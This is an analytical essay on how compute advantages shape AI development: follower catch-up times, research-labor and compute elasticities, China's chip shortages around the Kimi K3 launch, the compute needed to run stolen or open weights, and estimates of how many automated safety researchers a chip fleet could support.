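Suppose a large company, a medium-sized one and a hobbyist each keep their budgets constant. The large company is first to train a model with some new ability, such as finding flaws in software. A few years later the medium-sized company can train one too, and eventually so can the hobbyist. By then the large company's models have newer abilities that the others' models lack.

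The leader keeps its advantage as long as better performance remains possible and useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and anyone can now match the best of them. A voice-controlled device that accepts only a few commands gains nothing from understanding rare words. Rapidly diminishing returns can have much the same effect as a limit on performance.

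A leader can keep its lead longer if it raises its spending faster than others or keeps its methods secret. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing in 2023 about how it built GPT-4. A small advantage can also be enough when customers want only the best, as in financial trading, where a slightly faster program takes the profit. A company that builds its model into products people already use may also keep its customers after rivals catch up.

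The length of the lead depends on how fast training improves. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use historical rates: the computation in the largest runs grows fivefold per year, and better algorithms make each operation go 2.8 times as far. Effective compute, which combines the two, therefore grows 14-fold per year. If a follower grows at the same rate but always has a fifth as much, it reaches the leader's level after

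ln 5 / ln 14 ≈ 0.61 years,

or about seven months. With a tenth as much, it needs 10 or 11 months. Most of the measured lags are between three and eight months, which is somewhat shorter than a tenfold gap would produce. That is what one would expect if followers also learn from the leaders' models. In this calculation the lag never shrinks, because the leader's chips keep renewing it.

### The case that modest models catch up

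Gundlach and colleagues argue that even developers with tiny budgets will approach the leaders, because each increase in training compute improves a model less than the one before. They measure quality by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. Earlier experiments found that a well-designed model trained with C operations has a loss of about

1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7.

No amount of computation can remove the 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest shrinks as C grows, but halving it takes almost 90 times as much computation.

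They then compare two developers that each start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ operations. One keeps spending $1,000 per training run, while the other multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, chips get 1.4 times as cost-effective and algorithms 2.8 times as efficient each year. The table shows the resulting gap in loss. The last column replaces 2.8 with the rates cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 1.5 for the small developer and 2.5 for the leader.

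| Years | Leader's budget for one run | Gap if both get the same methods | Gap if methods favor large runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 0.15 |

With equal methods, the gap peaks after a little more than three years. After ten years, the leader spends 340,000 times as much as its rival for less than half the peak advantage. Methods that favor large runs delay the peak and nearly double its size, and after 15 years the gap is still larger than it was after one year with equal methods. The gap eventually closes in both cases.

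Gundlach and colleagues call the years before the gap closes a "governance window", when trusted organizations can study powerful models before everyone has them. A safety-minded developer that invested heavily would reach a given ability earlier and have more time to prepare for its spread.

### How the forecast compares with 2026

Gundlach and colleagues assume that the developer with $1,000 learns the leaders' methods immediately, but in 2026 the leaders keep many of their best methods secret. The forecast is for models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text, but leading developers now rely heavily on trial-and-error training, in which a model can learn things that no text contains. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their result holds for that kind of training.

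They found only part of the predicted convergence in actual models. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, the best models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had come much closer to the best models overall. But low prices partly reflect better ways of running models, including distillation from expensive ones. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed steady or growing, though they call that evidence inconclusive.

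The capability lags of Chinese and open models don't test the forecast directly, because Moonshot and Zhipu AI raise their spending every year. Studies also disagree about whether these lags are shrinking. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

People disagree partly because they measure different things. The MIT group revised its argument in 2026, when Fogelson, Brown and colleagues proved in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the gap between a leader and a small developer always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score out of 100. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is the number of computing operations. Hardly any useful measure grows that slowly. When C rises a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶, log(log C) rises by only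 7%.

The same models can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a model fails a task of many steps if it gets any step wrong. If its error rate is ε per step, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/ε steps.

| | Small developer | Leader | Gap in accuracy per step | Ratio of task lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% errors, 34 steps | 1% errors, 69 steps | 1 percentage point | 2 |
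| Later | 0.2% errors, 350 steps | 0.02% errors, 3,500 steps | 0.18 percentage points | 10 |

Someone who needs short answers would hardly notice the later difference, but it would matter a great deal to someone who wants a model to work alone for a week.

The choice of test also mattered for Kimi K3, which ranked near the top of a general index but far behind the American leaders on ExploitBench, the hacking test. ExploitBench scores have an upper limit, so Fogelson and colleagues' proof implies that small developers will eventually catch up on it if hardware and shared methods keep improving. But the proof doesn't establish when. Gaps on such tests widen before they narrow, and the leader may be well ahead for years.

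A rival that catches up late can still do serious harm with many dangerous abilities. Once a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Restricting the rival's chips can then delay the danger but not prevent it. An advantage in chips lasts longer where more ability always helps, as when attackers and defenders both keep improving.

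### When AI does the research

So far, the leader's researchers have been people, and no company can hire a thousand times as many of them. It might be able to run a thousand times as much research labor once its models can do the work. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap between developers even if the gap in chips stayed the same. But AI researchers would also need chips to test their ideas. Economists often describe such a combination with the formula

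R = [aL^r + (1 − a)C^r]^(1/r),

where R is the speed of research, L is research labor, C is experiment compute, and a is the weight given to labor. The number r determines how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If it is zero, extra labor is useless without extra chips. If it is high, clever researchers can make up for missing experiments by choosing them better.

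Suppose that L and C both start at 1 and that a is 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

R = 2 / (1/L + 1/C).

If labor rises to 1,000 and chips stay the same, R is 2/1.001, or about 2. Even unlimited labor could not raise it above 2. If the developer also has five times as many chips for experiments, R is 2/(0.001 + 0.2), or just under 10. When labor is abundant, a fivefold lead in chips therefore makes research almost five times as fast.

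| Elasticity | Research speed with 1,000 times the labor | Most that extra labor could achieve | Further gain from 5 times the experiment compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 5.0 times |
| 0.7 | 4.5 times | 5 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 266 times | No limit | 1.1 times |

The 0.7 comes from a study of labor and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if AI research resembles manufacturing, a shortage of chips would soon stop any acceleration from software alone.

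The way AI laboratories have grown is a reason to doubt such a low number. The formula treats both inputs alike, so at an elasticity of 0.5 a thousandfold increase in chips with the same staff would also only double the speed of research. Laboratories have added computing power much faster than staff over the past decade. If the formula were right at that elasticity, they would have wasted most of it, which the companies that paid for it evidently don't believe. But experiments have also grown. A laboratory that trains larger models may need larger experiments, so it could have far more chips without being able to run many more experiments that matter.

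### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity with and without this complication, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and they measured how much the companies increased their use of chips per employee in response. A large increase suggests that chips can replace people.

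When they counted chips alone, the elasticity was 2.58. With a again at 0.5, 1,000 times the labor would then make research about 330 times as fast. They next counted how many nearly full-size experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. That gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labor would add nothing.

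Neither estimate is reliable. Each rests on 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Whether the true ratio is a third or nine makes little difference, but any change in it over time could distort the results. The assumption especially weakens the count of experiments, because it keeps the number of full-size experiments constant. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. Below 1, a shortage of chips eventually stops progress, although at 0.89 research would still speed up about 16-fold with 1,000 times the labor.

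The AI Futures Project has estimated that 1,000 times the labor would make research about 25 times as fast, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.96 in the formula with a at 0.5. The estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, but the elasticity falls between Whitfill and Wu's extremes and seems more plausible than either. It implies that AI researchers would greatly speed up progress, but that the shortage of chips would waste 97.5% of the extra labor.

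Later work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor could replace human labor in research, but leaves out the possibility that computing power for experiments runs short. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier estimates inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

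The leading companies' spending suggests that more chips help. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. By October its researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. OpenAI could have used those chips for experiments, so it must think AI labor is worth having. But the share was probably tiny at first, and the first AI assistant a laboratory runs is likely to be more useful than the thousandth. In one test of agents that sped up the training of a small model, progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending.

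### Whether know-how can compound on its own

A developer with better methods can run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they may find still better methods. To see when this would keep accelerating, Whitfill and Wu describe the growth of know-how, A, as

growth in A = θ × A^φ × R^λ.

Here R is research effort from the earlier formula, and θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ measures how existing know-how affects the search for more. If φ is above 1, advances make further proportional improvements easier to find, and if it is below 1 they get harder. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work when many researchers work in parallel. With chips fixed, the condition for runaway growth depends on the elasticity:

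| Elasticity | Condition | If φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5, so growth slows |
| Exactly 1 | φ + λ × (labor's weight) > 1 | 0.85 with a weight of 0.5, so growth slows |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so growth accelerates |

The values in the last column are illustrative. If the elasticity is below 1, a lead in know-how can't keep compounding on fixed chips unless φ is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 implausible, because even a fixed staff of human researchers would then make ever faster progress. Better methods would not relieve the shortage of full-size experiments either. Each experiment would need less compute, but developers use the same efficiency gains to train larger final models, and the experiments have to grow to match. If the elasticity is above 1, a developer with better methods might pull away from a rival with the same number of chips.

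Cunningham and colleagues avoid the elasticity altogether and ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one. They multiply three quantities:

- how much algorithms improve when research effort grows by 1%, which they put at about 1%
- how much research effort grows when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- how many points a model gains from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each unit of improvement on a logarithmic scale

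Progress sustains itself if the product is more than 1, so each point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 and 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025. AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity at that time, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point.

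By this estimate, the feedback was too weak to sustain itself. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which strengthens the conclusion for that period. But it is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. Their survey evidence dates from April 2026, before several stronger models were released, so the current figure could be closer to 15%.

More chips help at every elasticity, because AI researchers run on chips too. A developer with five times as many chips as its rival could run five times as many AI researchers and have five times the experiment compute. In the formula, increasing L and C fivefold always increases R fivefold. Duplicated work would reduce the benefit. If λ is 0.7, the leader's know-how would at first grow about three times as fast as its rival's. The leader would have this advantage even if both developers began with the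 same methods and models, and could use it to pull ahead again after the rival had copied its latest results.

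## What a rival with an equal model but fewer chips cannot do

Suppose a rival's best model matches the leader's for a few months. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Lennart Heim predicted in April 2025 that China would probably reach this point within the year, and argued that it would matter less than people feared. RAND, where Heim led research on computing power, republished the article as the commentary that compares chips to factory equipment. Chinese models still lagged by about seven months on average through 2025, but the argument applies to any rival with an equal model and fewer chips.

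### One good model takes few chips

A single training run uses only a small part of a country's chips. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100 running at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed performs about 4.7 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so fewer than 900 H100s could have trained it in that time. A run a hundred times as large would need about 86,000, or 3% of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk counts for China at the end of 2025. A government that restricts chip sales can make a rival's whole AI industry smaller and more expensive, but it can't easily stop the rival from training one good model.

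By Heim's account, a country with more chips can support more leading developers, train more models at once, try more approaches and serve more customers at home and abroad. It can also spread the cost of training each model over more use, because a developer pays for training only once. If a model costs $500 million to train and customers use 500 trillion tokens, training adds $1 to the cost of every million tokens. For a rival that can serve only a tenth as many tokens, the same training adds $10.

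Heim also expected that if single training runs kept growing, China would find them harder to carry out. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be harder to coordinate. Moonshot seems to have avoided this problem by training Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

The claim about the number of developers has held up least well. ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026) reports that Alibaba previewed a model with 2.4 trillion parameters within days of Kimi K3's launch, a month after Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2. DeepSeek and MiniMax also train large models. China's chip shortage has not reduced it to one or two serious developers, though all of them might be further ahead with more chips. Heim's claim about serving customers has much better support.

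### Ten times as many AI workers

Heim likens AI systems to "virtual employees" who work like remote colleagues one never meets. The number a country can employ depends on its computing power. Heim argued that because the United States had roughly ten times as much computing power as China, it could put ten times as many AI workers into drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research, and the economic benefits would build up over time.

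A ratio of ten is probably too high for the United States and China. The chart in RAND's version gives the United States 77% of the world's computing power and China 12%, a ratio of about six. Epoch AI's more recent shares, 72% and 10%, give a ratio of about seven. The ratio between individual companies can be higher. Whatever the ratio, Heim assumes that an AI worker needs the same amount of computing power in both countries, and that both use the same share of their chips for such workers.

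A simple formula shows what this assumption involves. To process one token, a model multiplies each weight it uses by an input and adds the result to a running total. That is two arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per weight. A fleet's output is therefore

tokens per second = (fleet FLOP per second × share used × utilization) / (2 × active parameters).

- **Fleet FLOP per second** is the peak speed of all the developer's chips together. An H100 has a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ at 8-bit precision.
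- **Share used** is the fraction of the fleet that does this work, rather than training, experiments or something else.
- **Utilization** is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips actually reach.
- **Active parameters** are the weights the model uses for each token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it divides most of them among 896 "experts" and sends each token through only 16. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it uses 104 billion per token.

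Suppose a developer has a million H100e, uses half of them to run Kimi K3, and gets 25% of their peak speed. It can process

(10⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 0.25) / (2 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 billion tokens per second,

including the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. A rival with 200,000 H100e and the same model can process 240 million.

The rival gets exactly a fifth as much only if the other terms are equal, and it can change some of them. A developer with few chips can give up some quality to serve more people. Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token, so by this formula the same chips can process more than three times as many tokens with it as with Kimi K3. The rival can also concentrate its chips on one kind of work. If it uses half of its 200,000 H100e for that work and the leader uses a tenth of its million, each has 100,000 H100e on it.

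Software affects utilization a good deal. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, tracked how fast Nvidia's B200 chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro after its release. In six weeks, output rose from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt, with no change in the chips. But most of these improvements went into free software that any developer with the same chips can use, so they give the rival no particular advantage.

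### When memory sets the limit

The formula assumes that data always arrives in time, but the arithmetic units often sit idle until it does. When a model reads a prompt, it processes thousands of tokens together, so it uses each weight many times after fetching it from memory. When it writes, it produces one token at a time and has to fetch the weights again for each one. The chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data in and out of memory, then limits how fast it can produce tokens.

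Epoch AI calculated how quickly a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can run Kimi K2.6. The model's weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes per second, so fetching them takes about 0.9 milliseconds for every token written. Developers write answers for many users at once so that each fetch produces a token for every user. With 100 users, each of whom sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, the rack would spend about 0.92 seconds moving data and only 0.15 seconds calculating. With 870 users, moving data and calculating would each take about 1.3 seconds, so the rack would do nearly nine times the work in 40% more time.

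Those figures assume perfect hardware. When Epoch AI compared its calculation with 111 real test runs, it found that chips reached about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their stated bandwidth, partly because of time spent moving data between chips. Each user also adds to the load, because the chips must keep a record of the conversation in memory and read it for every new token.

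Long conversations take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate running Kimi K2.6. The last column shows utilization, which is the total number of input and output tokens divided by the simple formula's maximum.

| Tokens read and written per request | Tokens written per second | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|
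| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 27% |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 24% |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 10% |

Some of the decline comes from arithmetic that the formula leaves out, which the model does to relate each token to all the earlier ones. AI workers that spend hours on a task have long contexts, so the last row is the most relevant to Heim's argument. A fleet can run far fewer of these workers than its peak speed suggests.

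Bandwidth also makes some Chinese chips look better. Epoch AI compared Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the version of its newest chip with fast memory, with Nvidia's B300:

| | Ascend 950DT | B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 13.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second | 2 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 gigabytes per second | 0.2 gigabytes per second | None |

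The last row assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000, half as much as a B300, but Huawei has not published a price. Tech Buzz China estimates that one B300 can serve about as much as three to five Ascend chips. This estimate falls between the two hardware ratios, as expected for a mix of reading and writing.

Chinese developers can't count on this for long. The 950DT needs high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei is short of. Nvidia's new Rubin chips also have 5.5 times the 950DT's bandwidth, at 22 terabytes per second. And demand is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows 3.4-fold per year, while the number of tokens people use has been growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough, partly because many of those tokens come from small models. But a growing shortage would hurt developers with few chips the most.

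### Using chips to get better answers

A developer with spare chips can also use more tokens on each problem. Kimi K3 has three settings for how long it thinks before answering. According to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's report on the model treats using computing power after release, for longer thinking and longer tasks, as a way to improve results alongside larger training runs. Noam Brown, who leads research on reasoning at OpenAI, argues in remarks reproduced by 4o4 AI that comparing models by a single number has made no sense since 2024, because a model's intelligence depends on how much computing power it uses to answer.

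If so, two developers may have equally capable models and still give customers different results. Every score on Kimi K3's model card comes from the highest thinking setting. The card has no scores for the lower settings, so it is hard to tell how much performance customers lose when a developer has too few chips to offer the highest one.

It is easier to calculate the value of repeated attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

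1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. A developer with five times the chips can therefore be about four times as likely to solve such a problem as a rival with the same model. Extra attempts can also make up for a worse model. Kimi K3 completed the British and American institutes' simulated network attack once in ten tries. Ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each would succeed at least once about 65% of the time, which is about how often the strongest American models succeeded in a single attempt.

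Running many copies of a model on the same problem helps only if someone can recognize a successful attempt, which is easy for a cyberattack and much harder for a research plan. The copies also tend to share blind spots, so ten attempts help less than ten independent ones would. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts don't help at all.

### Kimi K3's first week

The launch of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 tested Heim's argument. Three days later, Moonshot announced that demand over the previous 48 hours had pushed it close to the limits of its capacity. It stopped selling new consumer subscriptions and promised to reopen them in batches as it added chips. TechNode reports that Moonshot gave all its available computing power to existing subscribers. The Decoder's *Moonshot pauses new Kimi K3 subscriptions after GPU demand maxes out* reports that the company also split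 its subscription into one plan for programmers and one for everybody else, to spread the load more evenly.

A popular launch can overwhelm any company. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that Moonshot clearly had too few chips for the surge, but probably mainly because it hadn't foreseen how popular Kimi K3 would be. The model's size made the shortage worse, because it has more than three times as many active parameters as Kimi K2.6 and would need about three times as many chips to handle the same traffic.

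Moonshot had to limit its customers again in October after it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, and poor forecasting explains less of what happened this time. Reuters' *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues* (2026) reports that the company apologized, gave subscribers back a quarter of their monthly allowance, and adjusted the model to write less and hand fewer tasks to other AI agents. Moonshot described the work it cut as unnecessary, but if some of it was useful, subscribers got a weaker product than the one Moonshot had launched.

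DeepSeek had a similar problem in the spring, but managed it through pricing. It charged up to 12 times as much for V4 Pro as for the smaller V4 Flash, and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity," according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Pro would have cost more anyway because it is larger. DeepSeek also warned that V4 would have trouble handling demand until Huawei's new chips arrived in the second half of the year, the South China Morning Post reported.

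Anthropic also rationed its service early in 2026, so a shortage alone doesn't distinguish Chinese developers from American ones. But Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Moonshot could hardly have made such a deal, and it still didn't have enough chips three months after its first shortage.

### Running Kimi K3 on other people's chips

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, eleven days after the launch. By the end of that day, seven companies were offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, mostly at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Software to run it was also ready, and outside engineers had worked with Moonshot and Nvidia to prepare for the release (LMSYS, *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3*, 2026).

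This is a serious objection to Heim's argument about commercial reach. Moonshot could not serve everyone who wanted Kimi K3, but other companies could, using chips that Moonshot might never have been able to buy. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that releasing weights lets a developer "unlock" the computing power that other people have built up. Chan thinks China's shortage of chips makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it. The Decoder reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, also thinks the shortage plays some part, but that he believes the Chinese government allows such releases mainly because it underestimates the dangers of AI. The American rule on remote use covers computing power supplied to Chinese companies, so it probably won't stop outside companies from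 hosting Chinese models.

Open release weakens the point about reach more than it weakens Heim's point about AI workers. Once anyone can download a model, the number of copies each country can run depends on that country's chips, no matter who trained the model. The United States could run about seven times as many copies of Kimi K3 as China could. Open release spreads a Chinese company's influence, but it gives the most additional labor to whoever already has the most chips.

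Moonshot also can't use the hosting companies' chips to test ideas for its next model. It would have to rent them like anyone else, and the new rule makes that harder. The release does help its research indirectly, because customers who go elsewhere free some of Moonshot's own chips and outside engineers improve the software that runs its models. Moonshot may also earn something from the hosts, since its license requires companies that sell access to AI models to make a separate agreement with it if their total revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months. But it loses money when a customer leaves for a host that pays it little or nothing. Any money or freed chips it gains are probably small next to the fleet of a leading American developer.

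### Stolen weights

A thief who takes a leader's weights, like a company that downloads Kimi K3, gets the full model at once but can run only as many copies as their own chips allow. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that they are too large for one server with Nvidia's B200 chips but fit on one with B300s, which have more memory. A state, or even a well-funded criminal group, could obtain a server like that.

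SemiAnalysis then tested the server on realistic work by replaying recorded programming sessions in which the model read a median of 142,000 tokens per turn. Output rose until about eight sessions ran at once. Beyond that, the server could not store the records of every conversation and had to keep recomputing them. Such a server normally has eight chips, so each chip supported roughly one session. SemiAnalysis ran the test within days of the release, and better software would probably raise the number. Still, a thief who wanted 10,000 copies of a similar model working on long tasks would need roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

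The thief may also have trouble with software. The companies that hosted Kimi K3 had documentation, ready-made programs and Moonshot's help. A new model can run badly at first even when its design is published. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced only one or two tokens per second for each user on AMD's MI355X chips, and AMD's engineers needed 26 days to make it more than 100 times faster. For more than a week, one of Nvidia's own programs ran the model without crashing but produced corrupted output. A thief who took the weights without the leader's code could face similar problems with no one to ask. That might delay it by some weeks, much less than the months it would take to train an equal model.

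A thief that is short of chips can't easily do what Moonshot did, because handing the weights to outside hosting companies would give up its secret and might give the model to its own rivals. But it has no customers to serve, so it can use nearly all its chips for whatever it stole the model to do. A thief that wants to find flaws in a particular company's software may need only a few servers, so the leader's larger fleet would offer little protection. A thief that wants to match the leader's research would need about as many chips as the leader uses for research, and stealing the weights doesn't provide them.

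## How many automated safety researchers a fleet could run

A leader with a large fleet of chips could use part of it for safety research. An automated safety researcher is a running copy of an AI model that researches how to make AI systems safe, and a developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. Lukas Finnveden, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made an early estimate of that number in 2023.

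Finnveden imagines a cautious leader that keeps pace with its rivals until its models can do useful research. The leader stops just before further progress would become dangerous and uses all its training chips for safety research until the others catch up. How much research it gets done depends on how many months ahead it is and how many tokens per second its chips can process.

### The 2023 calculation

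Finnveden took the number of tokens from a companion post, *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized*. In early 2023 the world's AI chips could together perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. Suppose a leader trains a model on a quarter of them for a year, at half their peak speed. That comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁸ operations. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and the usual rule at the time was to train on 20 tokens per parameter. A model with N parameters therefore needs 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, which makes N roughly 11 trillion. Once training is over, the same chips can run the model at

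(5 × 10²⁰) / (2 × 1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 23 million tokens per second,

or about 20 million in Finnveden's rounder version. Three guesses turn these tokens into researchers:

- 100 tokens produce as much progress as one second of human research.
- The model produces those 100 tokens in 10 parallel streams of 10 tokens each.
- Each stream runs at 50 tokens per second.

A stream finishes its 10 tokens in a fifth of a second, so each automated researcher works five times as fast as a person. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 months of human work in one month. Finnveden concludes that each month of lead provides the equivalent of 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months.

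The 15,000 is too low for these inputs. Finnveden gets it by dividing 230,000 seconds of research per second by 15, but the longer working day is already in the 15 and not in the 230,000. It is easier to count tokens. Each researcher uses 10 streams of 50 tokens per second, or 500 in all, so the chips can run

20 million / 500 = 40,000 researchers,

or 46,000 with the unrounded 23 million. Each month of lead then buys 600,000 to 690,000 months of human research rather than 225,000. The error matters less than the 100 tokens, a number that Finnveden admits to having more or less made up. If a second of research took 1,000 tokens, the leader would get a tenth as much.

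### The same estimate with current figures

As an illustration, take a developer with 1.7 million H100e, about what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It uses 10% of them to run safety researchers. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers and half its 8-bit speed, and reaches 20% of it. The model has 200 billion active parameters. The throughput formula gives

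(1.7 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 × 0.2) / (2 × 2 × 10¹¹) = 85 million tokens per second.

The model size and utilization are plausible but uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts GPT-5 at 50 to 300 billion active parameters and assumes that chips run it at 5% to 30% of their peak. A tenth of one company's fleet now produces nearly four times as many tokens as Finnveden expected from a quarter of the world's chips, because the model is about 55 times smaller than the one he assumed.

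To get the number of full-time human researchers, divide by the tokens that one second of research takes and multiply by three for the longer day:

| Active parameters | 100 tokens per second of research | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 200 billion | 2.6 million | 260,000 | 26,000 |
| 1 trillion | 510,000 | 51,000 | 5,100 |

The number of researchers grows in proportion to the chips, so a leader that stopped all its other work, like the one Finnveden describes, would get ten times as many. Even 26,000 researchers would be a lot, since the leading AI companies together employed about 10,000 people in 2025, by Epoch AI's rough count.

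These figures also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. At that rate, in seven and a half months a rival with a fifth of the leader's budget could afford as many researchers of today's quality as the leader can now. By then, the leader could also afford more researchers, or better ones.

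### How many tokens research takes

The table covers a hundredfold range because nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a second of human research. Epoch AI compared tokens with human work in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words per minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or about eight per second. The second counts the tokens a model uses to do the same work, since it may need more than a person. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, or 28 to 280 for each second of human work. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million.

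Research projects last much longer than an hour, and an agent has to keep rereading its notes and results. The best measurement comes from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*. They gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a small language model that had not been trained for conversation and asked them to raise its scores on six kinds of task. The agents chose the data and methods themselves and worked for 104 hours.

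Together they took in 29.8 million new tokens and reread 4.5 billion tokens from a cache, which stores text the model has already processed. Over 416 agent-hours, that comes to 20 new tokens per second for each agent, or about 3,000 if cached tokens count in full. Cached tokens should count for less, because the chips can skip most of the arithmetic for cached text, although they still have to fetch it from memory.

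Prices give a rough idea of the right weight. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the results of machine learning papers, lists prices for three models with a cache discount. Their developers charge between a fiftieth and a fifth as much for cached tokens as for new ones. With those weights, each agent in the experiment used the equivalent of 80 to 620 new tokens per second. (The agents wrote few tokens of their own.)

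If an agent gets as much done in an hour as a human researcher, 85 million tokens per second would support between 410,000 and 3.2 million full-time researchers. If it gets only a tenth as much done, the range falls to between 41,000 and 320,000. The measurements therefore fit the left and middle columns of the table, unless agents are far less productive than people.

### Chips for experiments

These estimates leave out the chips researchers need for experiments. Zhou and colleagues' agents spent only 9% of their time working and 87% waiting for jobs to finish. Each had eight GPUs to itself, and the GPU time cost $10,800 at rental prices, compared with $1,074 for running the agents. An agent therefore used more than seven GPUs for experiments and the equivalent of about 0.7 to run the agent itself, which is in line with the token counts.

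The number of agents a fleet can support is

agents = chips for safety / (experiment chips per agent + thinking chips per agent).

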